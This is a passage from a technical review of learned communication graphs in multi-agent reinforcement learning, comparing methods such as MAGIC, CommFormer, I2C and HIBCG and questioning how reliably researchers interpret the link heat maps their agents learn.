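### G2ANet: a gate, then weights

Liu and colleagues' mechanism, G2ANet, combines a yes-or-no gate with soft attention. They built it into a communication system, GA-Comm, and into a critic, GA-AC.

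To choose the links into agent i, G2ANet pairs i's vector with each teammate's vector and feeds the pairs into an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a list one item at a time and keeps a memory. With an ordinary LSTM, the gate for an early teammate couldn't depend on teammates later in the list, so Liu and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, which goes through the list both ways. The gate for car 2 can then depend on where car 5 is. Gumbel-softmax turns each output into a 0 or a 1. The order of the list can still affect the result, even though the teammates are interchangeable.

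The soft weights come from queries and keys, as in TarMAC. If w_ij is the gate and s_ij the score, then

α_ij ∝ exp( s_ij w_ij ),

x_i = Σ_j w_ij α_ij h_j,

where h_j is teammate j's vector and x_i is what agent i receives from the team. When every gate is closed, x_i is zero. The receiver can therefore ignore everyone, which softmax alone doesn't allow.

The gate appears twice. Closing B's gate sets B's score to 0 in the softmax, so the shares are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, as when zeros replaced B's message in TarMAC. The gate in the second formula then deletes B's message without redistributing its share, so the weights of A and C add up to 0.894. In a graph from this formula, a receiver's total weight can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and part of the difference between two receivers' totals comes from how many gates are closed.

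On Traffic Junction with blind cars, GA-Comm completed 99.7%, 97.6% and 82.3% of episodes without a crash on the easy, medium and hard versions. IC3Net reached 93.2%, 90.8% and 70.9%, and CommNet reached only 6.5% on the hard version. These are averages of ten runs. IC3Net differs from GA-Comm both in its gate and in averaging the messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing individual links. Li and colleagues list GA-Comm's 82.3% beside 82.2% for their own method, DICG-DE, but their cars could see the neighbouring cells and the cars in Liu and colleagues' GA-Comm tests couldn't, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

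### MAGIC: a Scheduler and a Message Processor

In MAGIC (Niu et al.), the Scheduler chooses the links for each round, and the Message Processor then combines the messages.

At each time step every agent encodes its observation, updates its memory and produces a message. The Scheduler first runs all the messages through a GAT layer, which gives each agent a vector that includes information about its teammates. It joins these vectors in pairs, passes each pair through a small network, and applies Gumbel-softmax to get a binary value g_ij for every pair. Because the small network takes both agents' vectors as input, it can select different senders for different receivers, which the original GAT weights can't do on a complete graph.

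The Message Processor then computes the weights with a modified GAT formula:

α_ij = g_ij exp(s_ij) / Σ_k g_ik exp(s_ik),

where s_ij is the usual GAT score. In a standard GAT, the sum runs over a list of neighbours, and being on a list is not a number that training can adjust. Here g_ij is a factor in the formula, so the result has a derivative with respect to each link, and the Scheduler can learn from the task reward without a training signal of its own.

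With B's link closed in the running example, A gets a weight of 0.881 and C gets 0.119, just as if B weren't there. But the combined vector c still has a derivative of 0.324 (v_B − c) with respect to B's link, where v_B is the content of B's message. Opening the link slightly would therefore move c toward B's message, and training can use this to work out whether opening the link would have helped. Training gets no such derivative for a sender that sparsemax has dropped.

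The released code differs slightly. MAGIC's attention layer, in *gnn_layers.py*, multiplies the scores by the links before the softmax and then sets the weights of closed links to zero. It can also rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, but doesn't by default. Without rescaling, A gets 0.787 and C gets 0.107, as in G2ANet. Anyone comparing MAGIC's weights between time steps needs to know which setting produced them.

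The Scheduler also makes missing links harder to interpret, because one car can influence another in the same step without a link between them. Suppose g_12 = 0, so car 1 gets no message from car 2. Car 2's message still went into the Scheduler's GAT layer, where it could affect which other cars sent messages to car 1. The same is true of G2ANet, whose LSTM processes every teammate before it sets any gate.

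### What MAGIC's results test

The best evidence that choosing links helps comes from the football drill. Over five training runs, MAGIC scored in 98.2% of attempts (the article's text gives 98.5%), against 91.0% with the Scheduler switched off. Even without the Scheduler, MAGIC beat GA-Comm, at 88.8%, and the best of the other baselines, at 73.5%. The Scheduler accounts for about 7 of the 9 points by which MAGIC led GA-Comm, but most of MAGIC's lead over the other baselines came from the rest of the system. Niu and colleagues' table has no version with randomly chosen links, which would have shown whether it matters which links the Scheduler drops or only how many.

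MAGIC's best scores are on Traffic Junction, where it completed 99.9%, 99.9% and 98.0% of episodes without a crash on the three levels. But the graphs were complete, so these scores test only the Message Processor. The code that Niu, Paleja and Gombolay released has a switch for each round that makes its graph complete, so it is easy to test complete graphs on other tasks.

In Predator-Prey, where the Scheduler was on, teams of ten predators needed 32.9 steps on average, compared with 35.8 for GA-Comm and 73.1 for CommNet. With five predators, the gap to GA-Comm was much smaller, at 12.7 steps compared with 13.1. Niu and colleagues also present heat maps of the links from this game, but they didn't measure the team's performance in it with the Scheduler off.

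MAGIC's claim to communicate more efficiently rests on a small experiment: three predators on a 5 by 5 grid, with one round of messages and three training runs. Niu and colleagues counted how many steps communication saved and divided by the graph's density, the fraction of cells in the adjacency matrix that hold a 1:

| | Density | Steps saved | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **MAGIC** | 0.644 | 7.562 | 11.743 |
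| **GA-Comm** | 0.514 | 5.868 | 11.391 |
| **IC3Net** | 0.638 | 6.421 | 10.058 |
| **CommNet** | 0.667 | 6.455 | 9.681 |
| **TarMAC with IC3Net's gate** | 0.856 | 5.958 | 6.956 |

MAGIC's headline figure of 27.4% more efficient communication is an average over the four baselines. Its advantage is 69% over the TarMAC variant but only 3% over GA-Comm, the one baseline that also chooses individual links. GA-Comm used fewer links, but MAGIC saved more steps.

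The densities also suggest that MAGIC's graph was far from sparse. CommNet, in which every agent sends to every other agent, has a density of 0.667, or six cells out of nine, so the measure seems to count the diagonal. MAGIC's 0.644 is about 5.8 cells out of nine, some of which may be links from agents to themselves. A dense graph isn't surprising, because MAGIC's training objective has no term for the number of links. For the same reason, an open link is weak evidence that the message was useful.

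### What newer methods add

Several recent methods train the graph on more than the task reward. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe two of them, GACG (2024) and LTS-CG (2025). GACG groups agents by how similar their recent observations are and uses the groups when it samples links. LTS-CG uses agents' past trajectories to compute a probability for each pair, then samples links from those probabilities. During training, it also has to predict future observations and infer the current state of the game. These extra tasks give training more information about each link, but they also change what a link may mean, since it could exist because it helps with prediction rather than because it helps the receiver choose an action.

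*Bridging Training and Execution via Dynamic Directed Graph-Based Communication* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents TGCNet, which learns a directed graph that changes at each step. During training, TGCNet repeatedly merges the graph's nodes to approximate the state of the whole game, so the critic doesn't need to receive that state directly. *SACHI* uses transformer layers instead of the graph convolutions in methods like DICG.

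Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCoUT* that most systems choose the whole graph again at every step, which gets harder as the team grows. Their system uses Gumbel-softmax to sort agents into a few soft groups every K steps, and makes agents more likely to choose recipients from similar groups. Suppose agent 1 belongs 90% to group X and 10% to group Y, agent 2 80% and 20%, and agent 3 10% and 90%. Multiplying the shares group by group and adding the results gives an affinity of 0.74 between agents 1 and 2, and 0.18 between agents 1 and 3. All else equal, agent 1 is then about four times as likely to choose agent 2 as agent 3. Each agent chooses at most one recipient per step, so a team of 100 sends at most 100 messages, compared with 9,900 if every agent messaged every other.

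SCoUT also gives each message its own credit. During training it removes one message from those the recipient received and computes how much the critic's estimate of future reward changes. The sender learns from that difference both whether to send and to whom. This signal comes closer to measuring influence than the others here, but a message can raise the critic's estimate without changing what the recipient does. Vora and colleagues report that the method still works with hundreds of agents, where older systems get worse. They discard the grouping module after training, so a drawing of the groups doesn't show who sends to whom when the team acts.

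Some researchers doubt that learned links justify the communication needed to choose them. GA-Comm, MAGIC and TGCNet must collect every agent's vector before deciding which agents should send to which. In *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, Ding, Lyu and colleagues object that this traffic grows with the square of the team's size, and that real channels lose messages. The survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues supports the concern about real channels. It lists no tests of GA-Comm, MAGIC, GACG or LTS-CG with limited range, limited bandwidth, noisy messages or lost messages, and the largest teams these methods were tested on had between 10 and 27 agents.

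Ding and colleagues' own system, MATCH (2026), has no links between agents, and so no graph of who sends to whom. Agents send their observations to a central hub, which reconstructs the state of the game and answers each agent's queries. This reduced communication volume by up to 12.9 times compared with other methods, and the agents can continue without the hub if it fails. The hub's weights show how much of each answer concerned each unit in the game, whichever agent reported it. Ding and colleagues designed the weights to favour nearby units, so a large weight on a close unit partly reflects that choice.

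## Can the graph be learned once, or built from measured influence?

GA-Comm and MAGIC choose the links again at every time step, which takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to say what any one link in the resulting graphs means. Some researchers have simplified this by learning a single graph and keeping it for the whole task. Others have defined links so that one appears when an agent's action or presence would change what another agent does, or when the link's benefit outweighs a stated penalty.

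### CommFormer learns one graph per task

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, present CommFormer, which learns a static graph. Its links come from a table α of N by N learned numbers, one for every pair of agents, and these numbers don't depend on what the agents observe. The designer sets a budget of S × N² links. In the main experiments S was 0.4, so a team of five had 10 links in 25 cells, or two per row. Training repeats four steps:

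1. The agents play with the current graph, which consists of the k = S × N largest entries in each row of α.
2. For the update, the system adds random noise to α and again takes the k largest entries in each row, so links just below the cut sometimes get a try. This is Gumbel-softmax with k winners instead of one.
3. Each agent compares its query with the other agents' keys, as in TarMAC, but a missing link gets a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of exactly zero.
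4. The system adjusts the network's weights w on one batch of play, and α on another.

The last step approximates a two-level problem:

choose α to minimize L_val( w*(α), α ), where w*(α) minimizes L_train( w, α ).

Solving this exactly would mean training a whole team for every candidate graph. CommFormer instead alternates between one step on w and one on α. The final graph therefore suits the network trained alongside it, and might suit another less well.

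Suppose agent 3's row of α is 1.2, 0.3, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the graph keeps the two largest entries in each row, agent 3 is linked to agents 1 and 4. A drawing of the graph doesn't show that agent 5's entry is only 0.1 below agent 4's, so α itself is worth looking at too.

The direction of the arrows is also unclear. Hu and colleagues write that each agent sends to k others, but a later formula lets agent i decide whether to *receive* by switching row i on or off, which makes sense only if row i lists senders. On that reading, the graph can show that many agents listen to one sender, but not that one agent needs more messages than another. The arrows also carry different information, because the agents choose actions in a fixed order and a link passes on the sender's action only if the sender comes earlier.

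### What the scores say about the links

Unlike Niu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues tested random links, trying ten random fixed graphs in each of several StarCraft scenarios. Performance varied widely, suggesting that a team's choice of links matters, not only their number. But they show the spread only in plots, and some of it may come from ordinary differences between training runs. On one of these scenarios, a method without communication had a standard deviation of 26.5 points across runs. Training several teams on each random graph would separate the effect of the links from these differences.

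Across 14 scenarios, CommFormer with 40% of the links matched full communication on ten and did worse on four. But on six of those ten, at least one method without communication also won 100% of its games, so those ties are weak evidence about the graph. The table shows win rates on five harder scenarios. The "gated" column is for a later version of CommFormer, and the team without communication is MAT, a similar transformer.

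| | No communication | Static graph | Gated graph | Full communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same** | 74.0% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| **5 marines against 6** | 81.3% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| **MMM2 (three unit types)** | 96.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 100% |
| **6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots** | 93.8% | 96.9% | 83.3% | 100% |
| **3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6** | 79.2% | 87.5% | 78.1% | 100% |

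The best case for the static graph is the first row, where it gained 26 points over MAT and lost nothing to full communication.

### Would another run find the same graph?

Hu and colleagues also show how the links change during training, for a team of one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots. The graph changes a lot at first, and later by only one or two links at a time. This is one of the six easy scenarios, and CommFormer wins every game there even when each agent communicates with just one teammate, so training provides little information about which links to keep. The graph may have settled simply because learning slowed down.

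Neither of the two CommFormer papers compares the graphs learned from different seeds. They compare seeds by win rate, and similar win rates don't imply similar graphs. There is some reason to expect the graphs to differ, because in a team of identical marines, swapping two marines changes the table but describes much the same arrangement, apart from their starting positions and their place in the order of action. Comparing the graphs would be easy, but their overlap would have to be measured against chance. Two unrelated graphs that each use 40% of the cells will share about 40% of their links, so only a clearly larger overlap would show that training keeps finding the same structure.

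### What a static graph can and cannot show

Each row and column of α belongs to an agent's slot in the team. If the same slot always holds the same kind of unit, a link can describe a lasting relation, such as a marauder listening to the medivac that heals it. If units get their slots at random, or if cars come and go as in Traffic Junction, a link between slots 2 and 5 doesn't describe a lasting relation.

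Even with fixed roles, the graph can't show which agents matter at a given step. It stays the same throughout a battle and keeps the links of units that have died. In this report's terms, a CommFormer link is a learned permission. Hu and colleagues suggest using the graph as a wiring plan, for instance in a warehouse where robots communicate through overhead wires. The attention weights along the links do change at each step, so any information about the current step would have to come from them.

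Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective*, a later version of the work, add a time gate. They argue that fully dynamic systems still need a channel between every pair of agents, because any link might open. Their gate only closes links that the static graph already contains:

g_ij(t) = g_ij · h_i(t),

where h_i(t) is 0 or 1 and depends on what agent i observes at that step. Training fixes α first and then learns the gates. A closed gate empties agent i's whole row, whereas a closed IC3Net gate empties a column. The gate therefore shows when an agent listens, but can't pick out one sender.

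In the fight of five marines against six, Hu and colleagues plot when each gate was open. Marine 3 always listened, marines 1 and 2 listened at some moments, and marines 4 and 5 never did. The static graph gives all five marines the same number of links, so a reader would wrongly conclude that marines 4 and 5 rely on their teammates. The team won slightly more often with the gates. But on the last three scenarios in the table, the gated team did worse than MAT, which doesn't communicate. A closed gate is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no use for a message. Adding a memory to the gate cut the five marines' win rate from 92.7% to 66.7%.

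### I2C: a link when another agent's action matters

Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, started from influence instead. In their system, I2C, agent i asks agent j for a message when knowing j's action would change what i should do. They measure this by

I_ij = KL( P(a_i | a_−i, o) ‖ P(a_i | a_−ij, o) ).

Here o is everything the team observes, a_−i is the actions of everyone except i, and a_−ij leaves out j's action as well. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

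Both distributions come from the critic's estimates Q of future reward:

P(a_i | a_−i, o) = exp( λ Q(a_i, a_−i, o) ) / Σ_a exp( λ Q(a, a_−i, o) ),

P(a_i | a_−ij, o) = Σ_b exp( λ Q(a_i, b, a_−ij, o) ) / Σ_a,b exp( λ Q(a, b, a_−ij, o) ),

where a runs over i's actions, b runs over j's, and λ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the better actions.

Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and the critic's estimates are:

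| | car 2 gases | car 2 brakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **car 1 gases** | 0 | 2 |
| **car 1 brakes** | 2 | 1 |

Car 2 is about to gas. With λ = 1, car 1 should brake with probability 0.88 if it knows this and 0.55 if it doesn't. The KL divergence between these two action distributions is 0.26. If car 2 were far away, the distributions would be identical and the divergence would be zero.

I2C labels a pair as worth linking if I_ij is at least a threshold δ. The agents can't compute I_ij while acting, because it requires everyone's observations and actions, so a separate network learns to predict the label from agent i's own observation and j's identity. If the network predicts that the pair is worth linking, i sends a request and j replies with an encoding of what it observes. Agents can only send requests to teammates they can see.

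### How a critic's mistake becomes a link

If the critic in the example estimates the value of both cars gassing as 1.5 instead of 0, the divergence falls from 0.26 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the link disappears, even though the danger on the road is the same. The opposite mistake can create a link between cars that don't affect each other.

Such mistakes are especially likely because the second distribution needs a value for every action that j *could* take. A trained team seldom tries bad combinations, so the critic has little training data on them. The scale of the estimates also affects the divergence, because the formula exponentiates them. Doubling λ in the original example raises the divergence from 0.26 to 0.55.

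The threshold has no natural value either. Ding and colleagues sorted the effects in the training data, tried cut-offs such as the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, and kept the one that worked best. A link therefore means that an effect was large compared with others in the same task. In their experiments, they trained the predicting network on data from a team that had already learned with another method, then froze it while the new team learned from scratch. So I2C's links reflect the dependence estimated by the earlier team's critic.

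The links are still useful. In a game where seven agents must spread out over seven landmarks, agents using I2C occupied 6.13 landmarks on average. Agents that asked everyone they could see occupied 4.69, and agents that asked at random, with nearly the same number of messages as I2C, occupied 4.79. This is good evidence that I2C picks better links than chance does, though it doesn't show that any particular message changed an action. The timing of the requests also makes sense, since the share of visible teammates that agents asked rose above 80% early in an episode, while they were settling who would go where, and fell to about 10% by the end.

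On Traffic Junction, I2C measures the effect of all incoming messages together and only decides whether a car should ask every other car or none. Adding it to TarMAC cut communication by about 37% on the hard version and raised the success rate from 89.2% to 92.2%. Cars asked most often before a junction and less often after it. A graph from this experiment would show when cars needed information, but not which cars they needed it from.

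### Decision Causal Communication: a link when a neighbour's presence matters

Ma, Luo and Pan (2021) objected in *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that I2C needs the whole team's observations and actions for training, and that a good threshold may differ from problem to problem. Their method, Decision Causal Communication (DCC), needs neither the whole team's data nor a threshold. It controls robots that cross a grid with obstacles, and each robot sees a nine-by-nine block around itself.

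Robot i first chooses a provisional action ã_i without communicating. It then erases neighbour j from its view and chooses again, which gives ã_i,−j. The robot asks exactly those neighbours whose absence changes the choice:

C_i = { j : ã_i ≠ ã_i,−j }.

Suppose robot i values moving up at 1.0 and moving right at 0.9, because two neighbours make moving right less attractive. Without neighbour j, the value of moving right would be 1.1 and i would move right instead, so i asks j. Without neighbour k, the value would be 0.99 and i would still move up, so i doesn't ask k. The graph links i to j but not to k, though both neighbours made moving right less attractive.

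Erasing one neighbour at a time can also miss both causes of a decision. If j and k stand one behind the other in a corridor, erasing either still leaves the corridor blocked. The robot takes the detour in both cases, so it asks neither, although it would have gone straight ahead if both were absent. The network's memory causes another problem. It carries over information from the previous step, so a neighbour no longer in view can still affect the choice.

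DCC doesn't use a critic for the whole team, but its links still depend on learned values, and an error in robot i's own estimates can change the result of a comparison. Robot i's request also contains its message and the positions of its neighbours, so information travels both ways along every link.

Ma and colleagues compared DCC with a version that always requests messages from the two nearest neighbours. With 64 robots on a 40 by 40 grid, DCC averaged about 1,800 exchanges, compared with about 19,500 for the other version, and succeeded more often when the grid was crowded. The nearest robots evidently aren't always the ones worth asking. But to choose which neighbours to ask, each robot has to run its network again for every neighbour it sees.

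I2C and DCC both come closer to measuring influence than an attention weight does, but neither quite measures what a reader of the graph wants to know, which is how much j's message affects agent i. I2C estimates whether j's *action* matters to i, and DCC whether j's *presence* does. Both do this before j has sent anything, and i may then ignore the reply.

### Links with a price

Another group of methods treats the graph as a hidden variable. It assumes that some unknown set of links would serve the team best and learns a probability for each. LTS-CG is one example. Another is BayesG, which Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025), in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built for traffic lights. Each agent controls one junction, and it can only communicate with neighbouring junctions on the road map. BayesG gives each permitted link a yes-or-no variable with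 probability q_ij, and trains the agents to maximize

E_q[ −L_policy ] − Σ_j KL( q_ij ‖ p ).

L_policy is the usual training loss, and p is a probability that the designer chooses in advance. The last term is the price of moving a link's probability away from p. If p is 0.2, for instance, a link with a probability of 0.9 costs

0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15,

so training should raise the probability that far only if the link improves the policy enough to pay for it.

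In BayesG, unlike in MAGIC, a useless link should drift toward p. If p is 0.2, a link with a probability of 0.2 is therefore one that training gave no reason to change, and the links worth looking at are those far from 0.2 on either side. Because BayesG uses the policy loss in place of a proper likelihood, a link's probability reflects how useful the link was in training, not the chance that two junctions affect each other. BayesG outperformed the methods it was compared with on road networks of up to 167 junctions, but that result is about traffic, not what the links mean.

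Information-bottleneck methods set a price on information instead. They minimize

−I(Y; Z) + β I(D; Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. Z is the combined message, Y is the right action and D is the input, including the graph. The messages should therefore predict good actions while retaining as little else as possible.

*Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck* (Ding, Du and colleagues) presents MAGI, which samples each agent's senders in proportion to attention weights and penalises any departure from equal weights. With four neighbours, equal weights incur no penalty, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 incur a penalty of 0.45. An uneven pattern therefore has to help the agents enough to outweigh the penalty, which ordinary attention doesn't impose.

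Ding and colleagues tested how well MAGI resists noise and attacks. On one StarCraft scenario under attack, it won 71% of games, compared with 56% for MAGIC and 45% for TarMAC. They also mention that they first tried deleting links at random, but this did little harm to the methods they tested, so they switched to an attack that searches for damaging changes. Many of the links in those graphs evidently made little difference to the result.

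### When the pattern comes from the designer

Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further with a system called HIBCG. It sorts agents into groups and makes links between groups much more expensive than links within them. For a link with mean strength μ and spread σ, the price is

½ ( (σ² + μ²)/σ_0² − 1 + log(σ_0²/σ²) ),

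where the designer sets σ_0 to 0.1 within a group and 0.01 between groups. If σ equals σ_0, a link with a strength of 0.1 costs 0.5 within a group and 50 between groups.

In a simulated battle with 64 agents, the learned groups followed the flanks of the battlefield, although nothing in training specified this. The adjacency matrix had dense blocks within groups and few links between them. Duan and colleagues reasonably take the blocks as confirmation that the method prunes links as intended, but the blocks are poor evidence about how the team coordinates. In these battles the penalty on links between groups was about 906 times the penalty on links within them, whether the team had 36, 64 or 100 agents, and the ratio was the same in training runs that failed. With 25 identical marines, where the groups meant little, it was still 652. So the groups may reveal something about the team, but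 the scarcity of links between them largely reflects the penalties the designer chose.

Removing HIBCG's messages left the scores unchanged to two decimal places, both in these battles and in StarCraft scenarios where the team's units vary at random. Duan and colleagues explain that each agent already saw enough for itself. The result makes the 64-agent graph even harder to interpret, because the graph is neatly structured and changes over time, but the messages along its links made no measurable difference to the team's performance.

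Link penalties that match the agents' real roles can still help. On MMM2, which has three kinds of unit, HIBCG won 81% of games with penalties matched to roles, 54% with the same penalty on every link, and 51% with higher penalties on links within groups.

### ExpoComm: a graph that follows a rule

ExpoComm (2025) uses an exponential graph instead of learning its links. The standard form numbers the agents around a ring and links each one to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. With 100 agents, each has only seven outgoing links, and a message can reach anyone in at most six rounds. The numbering rule explains every link, but the links don't show which agents depend on which others.

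Duan and colleagues compared ExpoComm with several learned graphs and with QMIX, a method that trains agents together but gives them no messages. These are win rates:

| | MMM2 | 25 marines | 8 random Protoss units | 10 random Terran units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **QMIX (no graph)** | 38.6% | 98.1% | 32.8% | 42.0% |
| **ExpoComm (fixed rule)** | 20.4% | 91.5% | 43.3% | 51.1% |
| **CommFormer (one learned graph)** | 77.4% | 98.3% | 36.3% | 45.9% |
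| **MAGI** | 52.8% | 97.5% | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| **HIBCG** | 81.4% | 97.2% | 44.8% | 50.9% |

CommFormer's static graph did well on MMM2, where each slot always holds the same kind of unit, but lost most of its advantage over QMIX when units varied at random, as we would expect if its links describe relations between slots. ExpoComm, which uses a fixed communication pattern, did about as well as HIBCG on the two random scenarios, so a high score there doesn't show that a learned graph has found the real dependences in the team. On MMM2, only one of ExpoComm's five training runs succeeded. Duan and colleagues suggest that a fixed pattern misses important links, such as those between healers and the units they heal. However, they ran ExpoComm with its official settings and didn't tune it for these tests, which may partly explain its failure on MMM2.

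## What have researchers seen in the graphs their agents learned?

A team can score well with a graph that doesn't match how its agents actually depend on one another, so researchers also inspect the graphs. They usually draw one as a heat map, point to a pattern, and explain it by what the agents needed at the time. These explanations tend to sound plausible, but researchers could often have found a plausible explanation for a quite different pattern too.

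Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found this problem in research on reinforcement-learning agents in general. They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output, and concluded that the explanations drawn from these maps often could not be falsified. They recommend using the maps for exploration rather than explanation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that only 7% of interpretability claims had experimental support.

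Four results could count against an interpretation of a communication graph. The pattern might disappear in other episodes, or in a team trained from a different random seed. It might appear just as clearly in an untrained network. Or removing the supposedly important links might not change how the agents behave.

### Predators that stop communicating

Niu and colleagues drew two heat maps of the links that MAGIC chose in one episode of Predator-Prey, with ten predators on a 20 by 20 grid. Darker cells mean a higher probability of communication. Agent 5 reached the prey at step 23, the other nine arrived over the next seven steps, and the episode lasted 31 steps. The map for the period before agent 5 arrived is dense, and the map for the period after is sparse. They attribute this difference to communication becoming unnecessary once the team has found the prey.

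These maps are better at showing when the agents communicated than which agents mattered. If nearly every pair communicates, no sender stands out, and a map covering more than twenty steps can't distinguish a crucial message at step 20 from a pointless one at step 3.

The timing is also odd. At step 23, nine predators had not yet arrived, and agent 5 was standing on the prey. If agents send more when others need their information, agent 5's column, which shows its outgoing links, should be darkest then. Perhaps one message was enough, since the prey stays put and the predators can remember its location. Or perhaps the others already knew roughly where to go. A predator moves at most one cell per step, so at step 23 all nine must have been within seven moves of the prey, whereas two random cells on this grid are about 13 moves apart on average. The team had apparently gathered near the prey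 before anyone reached it. In that case, the most important messages are in the dense map, where they are hardest to find.

Training doesn't obviously explain the sparse map either. A predator that has reached the prey stays there, so the messages it receives can no longer change its reward, and MAGIC doesn't penalize open links.

The reward may partly explain the drop in communication. Niu and colleagues used the "mixed" version of the game, in which each predator loses 0.05 per step until it arrives. Singh and colleagues had compared reward schemes in the same game with IC3Net. When the predators shared their reward, they kept their gates open almost all the time. Under mixed rewards they communicated less, and under competitive rewards they rarely did, stopping once they had reached the prey. So communication can drop because of whose reward a message helps, not only because the team needs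 less information. This explanation is tentative because IC3Net trains its gate differently from MAGIC. Repeating Niu and colleagues' heat maps with a shared reward would test it.

In the I2C experiments of Ding and colleagues, the prey move faster than the predators, so a single predator can't catch one. Predators close to a prey had to keep communicating with their neighbours. This fits the idea that predators stop communicating when there is nothing left to coordinate, although I2C chooses its links differently.

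It would help a lot to run a few hundred more episodes, align them by the step when the first predator reaches the prey, and plot the share of open links before and after. An untrained Scheduler would provide a baseline, since its yes and no outputs should be about equally likely whether or not anyone has found the prey.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) has a good way to decide how many episodes are enough. For each agent in a 1,000-agent network based on the social platform Bluesky, it compares the estimated average attention weights w̄ with reference weights w̄* from 10,000 samples:

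TV_i = ½ Σ_j | w̄_ij − w̄*_ij |.

If the estimated weights for three senders are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reference weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1, so a tenth of the weight is on the wrong sender. The paper settled on 4,000 steps from 200 episodes. It also extracted the weights by a second method, which did not significantly change its results.

Steps have to be grouped by stage before averaging, because an average over whole episodes would hide the change that Niu and colleagues noticed. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of a simulated driving agent, calls analysis within episodes essential. It also adjusts for the number of inputs of each kind. Pieces of the road map made up 71% of the agent's inputs and received over half of its attention, but each piece received on average 0.73 times an even share, compared with 4.56 times for each planned-route input.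 In dangerous moments, each nearby road user received five to eight times as much attention as each piece of road. Even with these precautions, the authors decline to claim that attention explains the agent's decisions.

### A satellite with a weight but no link

Dolan, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, studied agents that don't all act at the same time. In one of their tasks, simulated satellites must fly to assigned goals without colliding. Each satellite acts only once every few steps, and two satellites have a link only if they are within range and act at the same step. The only learned part of the graph is therefore the attention weights on those links.

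Dolan and colleagues plotted the weights that satellite 0, in a team of five, gave the others at three moments of one episode. At the start it had no links and gave the others exactly equal weights. Later it had a link to satellite 3 and gave it the highest weight. Later still it had links to satellites 1 and 4 and gave both high weights, but it also gave a fairly large weight to satellite 2, with which it had no link. Dolan and colleagues attribute this to satellite 0 having communicated more often with satellite 2 than with 3 or 4 during the episode. They conclude that the system learned to attend both to nearby agents and to frequent senders.

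The formula in the paper makes this hard to accept. A satellite's new state is

x_i' = W_1 x_i + Σ_j α_ij W_2 x_j,

where the sum covers only the nodes that have a link to i. Without a link, satellite 2 contributes nothing to this sum, whatever weight the plot gives it. The plot must include weights that the formula never uses, or else the software calculates something different. The equal weights at the start point the same way, because satellite 0 then had no teammate's message to weigh.

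Frequent communication is also an unlikely cause, because the weights are computed from distances and each object's position, velocity, goal and type, not from how often two satellites have communicated. Satellite 2 may have been close by but not acting at that step. Being close would also explain why the two had communicated often.

An untrained network would be a useful comparison because part of the pattern is built in. A rule that only lets linked satellites contribute makes them stand out even if the network has learned nothing. The informative comparison is between senders that all have links, such as satellites 1 and 4.

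Dolan and colleagues do have good evidence that the attention network as a whole helps, though this doesn't show that its weights can be interpreted. With ten satellites, of which at most two could act at once, the network improved the collision count by 92.4% and the success rate by 83.1% over a version without it. With up to five acting at once, the improvements were 39.7% and 69.4%.

### Coordination rules read from attention between actions

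*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of graph, in which each node is one action that one agent could take. Six agents with two actions each give twelve nodes. The system encodes each node as x = φ(o_i, a), where o_i is the agent's observation and a is the action, then combines the nodes with attention. Each agent receives a summary of the result before it chooses, so information does pass between agents, but the heat map shows relations between possible actions.

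They tested this on a one-step game. Each of six agents sees a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team wins only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. Agents that know only their own number can do no better than about 33%, by Gupta and colleagues' calculation. One way to reach that figure is for each agent to act whenever its number is above 2/3:

15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = 0.329.

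Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the best of the other methods 45%.

In the heat maps from the end of training, some attention heads have small blocks along the diagonal, where each agent compared its own two actions. In others, the "act" nodes of different agents attended to one another. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as counting, because whether an agent should act depends on how many others are likely to. They then added a penalty when two agents with nearly equal numbers both act. In this version, several heads put a lot of weight on links from "act" nodes to other agents' "don't act" nodes, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as reasoning about conflicts.

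If the two heat maps had been swapped, attention to "don't act" nodes could have been interpreted as counting, since it would show who is staying out, and attention to "act" nodes as conflict avoidance, since it would show the rivals. Both of an agent's nodes are also computed from the same private number, so a network can get the information it needs from either, and another training run might well settle on the other one. Gupta and colleagues trained each method five times to measure its scores, and comparing the heat maps from those runs would show whether the pattern is stable.

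They also argue that the agents can't be acting independently, because so much of the weight lies off the diagonal. But ten of the twelve nodes belong to other agents, so a network that had learned nothing and spread its weight evenly would still put 83% of it there.

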